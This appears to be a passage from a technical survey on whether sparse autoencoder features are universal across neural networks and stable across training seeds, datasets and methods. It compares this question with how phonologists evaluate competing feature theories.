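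Thasarathan and colleagues trained one dictionary of 6,144 entries on the final layers of three image networks. ViT had learned to classify photographs and SigLIP to match images with texts, while DINOv2 had learned without labels, partly by giving consistent representations to different views of the same image. The entries' strengths accounted for 59 to 77 per cent of the variation in a network's activations when computed from that network's own activations, and 25 to 45 per cent when computed from another network's. The networks therefore share a good deal of information, but far from all of it.

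More than a thousand entries were active equally often in all three networks. They could still have been active for different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often an entry active in one network was active in the other two for the same part of the same image. Among the 1,000 most important entries, those active in SigLIP were also active in the other two networks 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 33 per cent for ViT and 27 per cent for DINOv2. For the top hundred entries, it was 50 to 80 per cent.

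Universality and importance thus seem to go together. The number of joint activations had a correlation with importance of 0.63 across all entries and 0.89 among entries with more than 1,000 joint activations. Part of this link follows from the definitions. Thasarathan and colleagues measure an entry's importance by the size of its average contribution to the reconstruction, and an entry that is active more often tends to have both a larger average contribution and more opportunities for joint activation. The measure also does not show how much the network's output depends on the entry.

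Training a joint dictionary also favours shared entries, because they help reconstruct activations from all three networks. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each network separately. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.5. By this generous standard, 38 per cent of the joint dictionary's entries had a match in ViT's own dictionary, 26 per cent in DINOv2's and 23 per cent in SigLIP's. They conclude that joint training uncovers shared concepts that separate training misses. Some of the unmatched entries may instead be compromises that separate training has no reason to produce. The entries with the most joint activations were more likely to have a match, which makes them the best candidates for universal features.

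A few entries were active only in DINOv2 and responded to converging lines of perspective, tilted scenes, the top faces of boxes and other signs of three-dimensional shape. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image. If they are right, a network's task can determine which features it learns even when the images show the same kind of world. The joint dictionary also contained an entry for curves, the feature Olah and colleagues began with. All three networks had it, but DINOv2 responded more strongly, especially to large curves.

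### Grammatical features across languages

Researchers can also compare features within a single multilingual model by changing the language of the input. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model. For each language and each grammatical category, such as tense or number, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the category from the model's activations.

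Brinkmann and colleagues selected the 32 dictionary features that most influenced each probe and compared the selections across languages. The selections overlapped by up to 50 per cent, which is about the overlap between two sets of 32 that share 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Another responded to plural nouns in languages as different as English, Finnish and Indonesian.

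Deleting every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 per cent, close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 67 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. Since a probe might use information that the model does not, Brinkmann and colleagues also adjusted the strengths of such features during translation, and found that they could change the tense, gender or number of the model's output.

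These are the features most like those of phonology, since a few grammatical categories recur across many languages and have a demonstrated role. But their recurrence inside one network does not show that different networks would learn them. All the languages pass through the same weights, and a network with limited capacity can save space by using one plural feature for all of them. The SAEs were also trained mostly on English text, which may have favoured features that fit English grammar.

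### Swapping features between languages

A feature can be active in two languages without having the same effect in both. In the workshop paper *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this by moving features' values from one language to another. They gave five small language models the same school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept the problems that a model had answered correctly in all six languages and trained SAEs that allow 128 active entries at a time.

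They first measured what share of the 128 entries were active in both languages for the same problem. The share was 87 to 96 per cent in Gemma, depending on the layer, but only 4 to 6 per cent in Llama and 1 to 17 per cent in Phi. In two Qwen models, it rose from under 16 per cent in the earliest layers tested to more than 50 per cent in the last.

To swap features between, say, French and English, Bogdanov and Huang took a model's activations at corresponding points near the end of its reasoning in each language. They found the entries active in both and replaced their French strengths with the English ones. Then they rebuilt the French activations, added back the part the SAE had failed to capture, and let the model continue. If the entries are interchangeable, the next-token probabilities should hardly change.

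The swap often changed Gemma's predictions a great deal. At the first layer tested, the two languages shared 96.5 per cent of their active entries, yet the swap changed the most probable next token in 63 per cent of cases. In Llama, it did so in between 9 and 18 per cent. A swap replaces more than a hundred values in Gemma and about seven in Llama, but the disruption per swapped entry was generally no lower in Gemma. An entry that is active in both languages is therefore not necessarily interchangeable between them, even in a model where nearly all active entries are shared.

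Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of SAEs with an extra term in the loss that rewards similar entries for the same problem in any language. They compared the resulting activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far inputs that are similar to each other in one set of activations are also similar in the other. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating either set does not change it. The new SAEs raised CKA between languages at nearly every layer of every model, by as much as 0.67 in Llama. Disruption per swapped entry fell at all 25 Qwen layers, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma. Features can therefore become much more similar across languages by a standard measure without becoming easier to exchange.

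Swapping comes closer than correlation to the way phonologists identify features, because it measures how the rest of the network uses them. It is also a strict test, because an entry could mark the end of a sentence in both French and English but usually be stronger in one of them, and swapping the values would then cause disruption even though the feature means the same thing. In 12 of 14 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language caused less disruption than values from a different problem, so the shared entries did carry relevant information in most cases. One exception was Gemma's ordinary SAE, where values from a different problem caused no more disruption. The most consistently shared features marked punctuation and phrases that introduce the answer, which suggests that much of the sharing concerns the layout of a solution rather than the arithmetic.

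### Models that each learn one language

Testing whether different languages independently lead to the same features requires models that have each learned only one language. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, proposed training SAEs on such models and matching the features by their activations. This study would be the closest counterpart in interpretability to Mielke's survey, with the advantage that no model could have inherited a feature from another.

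In a follow-up, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared whole layers instead of dictionary features. They used the Goldfish models, which share an architecture but have separate vocabularies and training texts, and gave each pair of models translations of the same sentences. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78. When they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer lined up, it fell to 0.17.

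Agreement was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). It grew with the amount of training text, and differences in syntax predicted it better than model quality did. Zhou and colleagues then used parallel sentences to find a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. They had models complete sentences about capital cities and inserted rotated activations from the English model into the German one. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. The two models therefore share more than a pattern of similarities, because activations from one work in the other after a rotation.

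Chinese and Arabic models agree far more than chance would predict, though the languages lack the common history that could explain agreement between related ones. The agreement could instead come from the models' shared architecture, or from texts in all languages describing much the same world. Zhou and colleagues found similar agreement between larger models from different research groups, which makes the architecture a less likely explanation. These results leave open whether the individual features match, the question Zhou and Salhan had asked.

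The comparisons differ in which of the possible causes of recurrence they can exclude.

| Study | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Seed | Architecture, training data, SAE method |
| Wang and colleagues | Architecture | Training data, tokens, SAE method |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | Task, training data and network | Test images, dictionary |
| Brinkmann and colleagues; Bogdanov and Huang | Language of the input | Network, dictionary |
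| Zhou and colleagues, main experiment | Language and training data | Architecture, meaning of the test sentences |

Wang and colleagues can show that a feature doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, but their networks may agree because they were trained on the same text. Zhou and colleagues can show that networks agree even when trained on different text, but not that this agreement extends to single features. When several things differ at once, as in the vision study, agreement is more impressive, but it is harder to explain why networks disagree. Wherever every network gets the same kind of SAE, the method could be causing the agreement.

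### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when their architecture, training data and type of input differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a scene and a sentence describing it are both records of the same events. Huh and colleagues argue that a network must model those events to predict either kind of record well.

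"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why networks should arrive at the same model of the events behind their data. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for many, and training tends to favour simple solutions. In this account, features recur mainly because networks model the same world, and partly because of how they learn.

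Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores that rise with the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can raise these scores. For CKA and related measures, the score that unrelated networks would get by chance rises with the ratio of neurons in a layer to test inputs. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

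Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by measuring what scores chance can produce. They shuffled the inputs many times, so that images no longer matched their captions, and each time repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They then set the original scores that fell within the range produced by chance to zero and rescaled the rest.

After this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for measures that compare all the inputs at once, such as CKA. It remained for measures based on nearest neighbours, which find the *k* inputs most similar to a given input in each network and count how many are the same in both. For *n* inputs, the expected overlap by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), or 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, however large the networks are. Inputs had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them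 differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Later papers dispute what this result means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers alone can remove the trend in CKA, so convergence on the overall structure remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is hard to attribute the contrast to local versus global structure alone. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Koepke and colleagues that agreement on nearest neighbours can depend heavily on the scale of the test.

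The correction weakens Zhou and colleagues' results less. They compared each CKA score with one for shuffled sentences and found a large gap. Agreement between models of the same size also increased when one was trained on more text, so network size can't explain the whole trend.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between two sets of activations doesn't establish that either represents the world, because both might reflect the same accidental correlations. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations to perform tasks, as the swapping and rotation experiments begin to do.

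Few of these results concern dictionary features directly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares several networks using SAEs trained on them. Nearest neighbours typically matched better across networks when they were computed from the strengths of SAE entries instead of the raw activations, especially if one network processed images and the other text. This suggests that SAEs preserve what networks have in common and discard some of what they don't. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across* (2024) reports that the feature spaces of different language models have similar overall arrangements. But networks can have the same neighbours without having the same features. Two networks may both place a spaniel next to a terrier, one because of their fur and the other because of the shape of their heads.

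## The case that dictionary features depend on data and method

When the dictionaries of two networks differ, the cause could be the networks or the SAEs. Training two SAEs on the same network rules out the network as the cause. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed. In one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the 131,000 features in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other.

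This result challenges the universality hypothesis, and it also makes it hard to regard a dictionary as the list of features that a single network uses, because the list changes when the analyst picks another random seed. The second problem is separate from the first, since two networks could learn different features while each still had a definite list of its own. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than an exhaustive inventory.

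### Matching two dictionaries

The entries of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up across dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the first entry of dictionary A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first entry of dictionary B and 0.8 with the second, while A's second entry has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing the two most similar entries first would give a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The algorithm instead pairs A's first entry with B's second and A's second with B's first, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65.

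Each dictionary entry has encoder weights, which detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired it with the same partner at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Feature stability is the probability that a feature will have a match under this test after retraining with another seed.

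This threshold has some support, though any threshold is a convention. The pairs fall into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. In an earlier blog post on the same work, the research group EleutherAI reported that a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99 per cent of the entries for which the encoder and decoder pairings disagree. The one-to-one rule matters less, because letting each entry take its best match barely changes the proportion of shared features.

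### Dictionary size, sparsity and type of SAE

For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, the share was 42 per cent. (The blog post had given 53 per cent for SAEs of the same size on the same layer.) The share fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more entries to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Most of their SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* strongest entries for each input and set the rest to zero. On GPT-2, SAEs with a sparsity penalty, like the one in the invented speech network, agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of this kind had found that over 90 per cent of GPT-2's features recurred across seeds.

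The 30 per cent figure therefore depends on the size and type of SAE, and is not a fixed property of Llama. An analyst who wants stable features can use a smaller dictionary or another type of SAE, but a smaller dictionary leaves more out.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss. A local minimum is a dictionary that no small adjustment can improve. Suppose the invented speech network has a third neuron, with activation 4 for any nasal sound, and its dictionary has one spare entry. The entry could go to *b*, which combines voicing with closed lips, or to *n*, which combines voicing with nasality. If the two sounds are equally common, both choices lower the loss by the same amount, and the random starting values determine which sound gets the entry.

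### Feature splitting

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that their feature for base64 text split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar division in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, where one entry responds to words that begin with a lowercase *l* and another to words that begin with a capital *L*. To detect such cases automatically, they trained a simple classifier to recognise a word's first letter from the most useful entry, then from the best two, and so on. If adding another entry clearly improved the classifier, they counted the feature as split.

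Splitting does little harm if the analyst notices it, because the two entries together still cover every word that begins with L. But the number of features the network has for L then depends on the dictionary size the analyst chooses.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows the same problem in a simple case. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries learned to reconstruct points on a circle, and each entry covered one arc. A circle has no natural divisions, so the number of arcs depends only on the size of the dictionary.

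### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. In a later layer of Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found that dictionary entry 6510 looks like a feature for words beginning with S. It is active for most of these words but not for *short*. Entry 1085 is active for *short* instead, and its direction contains a small component of the "begins with S" direction. That component is about a fifth as large as in entry 6510, but entry 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the "begins with S" direction.

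Chanin and colleagues then had Gemma name the first letter of *short*. Deleting entry 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for S. When they removed the S component from the entry first, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The network therefore treats *short* as a word that begins with S, and the exception exists only in the dictionary. The Japanese voicing pattern, by contrast, itself leaves out *p*, so any correct description has to include the exception.

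Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Whenever *short* occurs, the feature for words beginning with S is present too. If the two features have directions at right angles and a strength of 1 each, separate entries add 2λ to the loss. A single entry for both adds only √2 λ (about 1.41λ), and the reconstruction is equally exact. The same thing happened earlier in the invented speech network, where the voicing entry was inactive for *b* once *b* had its own entry.

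Choosing the right number of entries does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues invented four features and trained an SAE with exactly four entries. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only with another, it merged the other feature into the dependent feature's entry. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

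EleutherAI suggested in a blog post that absorption might also explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds learn different features. In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main reason, because absorption increases with longer training and with fewer active entries, but both changes lead dictionaries from different seeds to share more features.

### Meta-SAEs and canonical units

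In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size might still be the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

One test of completeness, called stitching, moves single entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked; if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For instance, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries has one for the phrase "make sure" that resembles nothing in a dictionary with 768. When the phrase occurs, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rises about twice as much as the larger one's. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match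 in the smaller dictionary.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are less likely to be atomic. Leask and colleagues showed this with a meta-SAE, an SAE that learns to reconstruct the directions of another SAE's entries instead of a network's activations. They described each entry in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 as a combination of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The new entries also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2, so the larger dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of features from smaller ones.

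These decompositions are informative but incomplete. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of an entry's components and asked to choose the original entry from five candidates, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounts for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the entry for Einstein may well contain something specific to Einstein that its components miss. The components also depend on the meta-SAE's size and sparsity setting, so they are no more canonical than the entries they replace.

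Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and advise analysts to choose a size that suits the task. Their experiments covered two language models and no very large SAEs. They leave open whether canonical units exist and whether another method could find them.

### The text an SAE learns from

An SAE is trained on the activations a network produces as it processes a set of texts. These texts are separate from the ones the network was trained on, so an analyst can change them without changing the network.

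The blog post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives an example from a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. An SAE trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable entries, but an SAE trained on chat data did better. Refusals are rare in ordinary web pages, so dictionary entries for them would have done little to reduce the first SAE's training error. Its dictionary would have misrepresented a network in which refusal plays an important part.

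The training text also affects how many features recur across seeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike the network's own training data, so they trained each network's SAEs on text that the network had generated. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of features recurred across two seeds with this text, but only 13 per cent did with FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71 and 61 per cent.

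However, the generated text had no advantage over ordinary web text, which suggests that web text is already familiar enough to the networks. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 10 per cent of features recurred with either kind of text. These SAEs were trained on only 150 million tokens, and short training may partly explain their instability.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of data quantity by comparing SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features in Gemma 2 2B that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the number of active entries across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

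| Tokens | BatchTopK features shared with the reference | ReLU features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs' reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's long before their features matched. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with different features, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE has found particular features.

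The encoder and decoder pairings agreed for 67 per cent of BatchTopK features even at 5 million tokens, far more than the strict criterion suggests. This agreement may mean little. In an example Ghosh and colleagues give from the ReLU SAEs, a feature for the word "average" matches one for mathematical formatting, with a similarity below 0.2. Both are entry 2,782 in their dictionaries, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless the two SAEs started from the same random values. If they did, some of the agreement could be left over from the start of training.

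An SAE's results depend on which activations it is trained on, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared randomly sampled activations with activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The random samples gave better reconstructions, but the varied samples usually gave features easier to describe in words.

They also proved that an SAE trained on a sample will approach the same features as one trained on all the data under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best dictionaries contain the same features. More data can help an SAE find the best dictionary, but it can't ensure that there is only one.

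### Moving a dictionary to a fine-tuned model

A base model is trained to predict text, and developers usually turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions or conversations. If a dictionary still works on the fine-tuned model, it cannot depend too closely on one set of weights.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as SAEs trained on that model, except at the deepest layer. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* compared Gemma 1 2B with its instruction-tuned version, using a separate SAE for each model. The similarity between the two sets of features as a whole was 0.84, against 0.008 for random pairings. The 0.84 figure covers only about half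 of the feature pairs, since the rest had been filtered out.

A dictionary trained on a base model may not work well on a fine-tuned version of that model. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found that a dictionary from Mistral 7B worked well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, but a dictionary from Gemma 2B worked much worse on a version fine-tuned for Python code. The activations of the two Mistral models had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.67 for the Gemma models. The fine-tuned Gemma model had also gone through an extra round of training, because its developer started from the instruction-tuned model.

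These results suggest that fine-tuning often changes a network's activations very little. They are weaker evidence about individual features, because a dictionary that reconstructs the base model's activations will also reconstruct very similar activations, whether or not its entries are units that either model uses.

### Readable features that only one seed finds

One reply to Paulo and Belrose is that the unshared features may be just as real as the shared ones. A network could have far more features than any dictionary can hold, so dictionaries trained from different seeds might contain different selections of them.

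Many unshared features have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions scored 0.72 on average, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and features that recur in more seeds score higher on average. Still, a considerable number of features with good scores appear in only one dictionary.

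If SAEs trained from different seeds each learned a random selection from one long list of features, adding seeds should keep producing matches for the unmatched features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Nine seeds are too few to show where the share would settle, and rare features might need many more seeds before a match appeared.

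A feature can have a clear meaning without being a unit of the network. The entry for *b* in the invented speech network and Gemma's entry for *short* both have clear meanings, but the sparsity penalty could have produced either one.

### Training SAEs to agree

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to make SAEs more stable by adding a small penalty on the size of their weights. In a small Pythia model, the share of features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

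The gain is smaller in absolute terms than the percentages make it look, because they count only live features. The penalty eliminated about 90 per cent of the entries, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely. The number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without it to check.

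They also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the activations pushed the model's text towards the feature's meaning. This succeeded in 6.3 per cent of trials without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it. But the second figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features, for which they could not obtain a valid description. Counting those trials as failures would lower the rate to 8 per cent.

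In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability to the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates the strengths of all the entries in a single step, and its errors affect how training adjusts the dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the strengths that give the best sparse reconstruction with the current dictionary before updating the dictionary. It also penalises entries that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

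Across four vision and language networks, matched entries in ConSDL dictionaries trained from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. The strengths of matched entries also agreed 13.3 per cent better than with the best alternative. Almost no entries were dead or duplicated, so ConSDL did not achieve this agreement by shrinking the dictionary.

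Other methods use agreement between SAEs as a criterion. Mutual Feature Regularization trains several SAEs at once and rewards them for having similar features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) pooled the distinct features found by different seeds to build more stable SAEs. They also found that the unstable features lie in subspaces that recur across seeds.

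### Whether imposed agreement reveals real units

Two SAEs trained with the same seed, data and settings will agree perfectly, so their agreement is not evidence about the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they think an earlier study's success in matching features across layers probably depended on this.

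Agreement between two SAEs is weak evidence when training directly rewards it. Their similarity then shows that a solution with similar features exists, but not that the network favours it over others. ConSDL provides stronger evidence because each run uses no information from the others.

A poor dictionary can still have a high agreement score. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on similar entries, agreement between seeds for the image network CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries became duplicates.

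Choi and colleagues also tested ConSDL on artificial data made from a known dictionary. Across different methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. They note that agreement alone does not establish recovery, but they consider it a useful substitute when the true dictionary is unknown.

Choi and colleagues selected the features for each input in their artificial data independently, and Chanin and colleagues had found that even ordinary SAEs can recover independent features. The data therefore leave out the most troublesome case, absorption, which arises when one feature implies another, as *short* implies an initial S. The merged solution then has the lower loss, so better training should lead every seed to it, and the seeds would agree on an incorrect description of the network's features.

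Agreement between seeds does not establish which dictionary size is right. A small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP has an entry for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large has six corresponding entries, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Choi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since larger dictionaries reveal finer concepts. It also means ConSDL features can be stable across seeds without being atomic.

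### Rival feature theories for the same languages

Phonologists have also described the same data with different features. The three theories Mielke tested reflect different choices, such as whether to define features by sound or by articulation. Switching between them is more like changing the type of SAE than changing its random seed.

Dresher's four analyses of /i a u/ are a closer parallel to a change of seed. The method and the vowels stay the same, but two analyses use [back] and [low], and the other two use [high] and [round]. The inventory alone doesn't favor either pair, just as the loss doesn't favor a spare entry for *b* over one for *n*.

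Phonological features have also split and merged, as the opposition between grave and acute sounds did, but phonologists can argue about such cases using evidence besides how well a description fits. In Tulu, labial consonants and rounded vowels have the same effect on a following vowel, which is a reason to give them a common feature in that language. For /i a u/, phonologists can look at which vowels trigger a change or merge with each other. An SAE's loss provides no such evidence, so choosing between two dictionaries with equal losses requires intervening in the network, as Chanin and colleagues did with *short*.

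## How much agreement arises without shared features

*The Sound Pattern of English* can describe 71 per cent of the active classes in Mielke's survey, while two dictionaries for the same layer of Llama shared only 30 per cent of their features. Judging whether these figures are high or low requires a baseline, the agreement that would appear if there were no shared features. Some agreement arises by chance, some because a method of description is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and some because the languages or networks compared are not independent of one another.

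### Random sets of sounds

To estimate how often a class would be natural by chance, Mielke made a random counterpart for each of his 6,077 classes, with the same number of sounds drawn from the same language. Matching the number matters because small sets are more likely to be natural classes by chance. Among the eight Turkish vowels, for example, the three vowel features pick out 12 of the 28 possible pairs (43 per cent) but only 6 of the 70 possible sets of four (9 per cent).

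The table shows how many real and random classes each theory can describe, either as one natural class or as a combination of up to three. A few of the combinations subtract one natural class from another.

| Feature theory | Real, one natural class | Random, one natural class | Real, up to three | Random, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* | 59.9% | 5.7% | 88.4% | 49.9% |
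| *The Sound Pattern of English* | 71.0% | 7.9% | 96.0% | 60.3% |
| Unified Feature Theory | 63.7% | 4.6% | 89.5% | 49.2% |

Chance explains very little of the theories' success in describing single natural classes. The features of *The Sound Pattern of English* describe nine times as many real classes as random ones, and those of Unified Feature Theory describe 14 times as many. The features clearly capture real structure, as Mielke agrees, but even the best of the three theories fails to describe 29 per cent of the real classes.

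Random sets are also an easy baseline to beat, because if phonetic similarity shapes sound patterns, real classes will differ from random ones whether or not anyone has innate features. Mielke therefore tested whether similarity alone could distinguish real classes from random ones. He treated consonants as similar if listeners often confused them in Wang and Bilger's (1973) experiment with 25 English consonants. A clustering program then grouped each language's consonants by similarity. A class scored 0 if it was one of these groups, and scored worse the further its other members lay from the largest group inside it. In the rival model, based on *The Sound Pattern of English*, a natural class scored 0 and any other class lost a point for each additional natural class it required.

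Both models scored real classes significantly better than random ones, and Mielke found no significant difference between the models' performance. The test covered only 59 classes from 16 language varieties, too few to show that the models are equally good. But a model with no features, built from one experiment on English consonants, came close to a carefully designed feature theory. A feature theory's success at separating real classes from random ones is therefore weak evidence that features are innate.

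### Random directions in a dictionary

The same question for dictionaries is how similar two random directions would be. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 neurons per layer, so each dictionary entry is a direction in 4,096 dimensions. If the space is rotated until one direction lies along an axis, the cosine similarity of the two is simply the other direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, and a typical cosine is

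√(1/4,096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

Jedryszek and Crook use the average absolute value instead, √(2/πd) for *d* dimensions, which gives about 0.012 here.

Searching a whole dictionary for the best match raises the figure, but not by much. For 131,072 random entries, the average best cosine is at most

√(2 ln 131,072) / 64 ≈ 0.08.

Paulo and Belrose required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match. Chance would produce practically no overlap at that threshold, so 30 per cent is a great deal by comparison.

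The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, so it underestimates how much agreement SAEs would show without shared features. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct them will favour those directions. If all the variation were spread evenly over 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions in that space would be 0.1, and the limit on the average best match would rise to 0.49. With only about 48 dimensions, the limit would reach 0.7.

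In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that the shape of the activations matters in practice. They trained SAEs with random, fixed directions, so only the encoder could learn. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, directions drawn evenly from the whole space accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the activations, while directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations (the same pattern of variation) accounted for 57 per cent. A fair baseline for matching would put pairs of random dictionaries with the activations' covariance through the same matching procedure as the real ones.

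### Combining natural classes

A nativist can describe many irregular classes as unions of natural ones, but the same method also describes many random sets of sounds. If a theory gives every sound in a language its own combination of features, each sound is a natural class by itself, so any three sounds form a union of three natural classes. Combinations of up to three natural classes cover about half of the random sets in two of the theories and 60 per cent in the third. Mielke concludes that describing an irregular class in this way does not count in a theory's favour.

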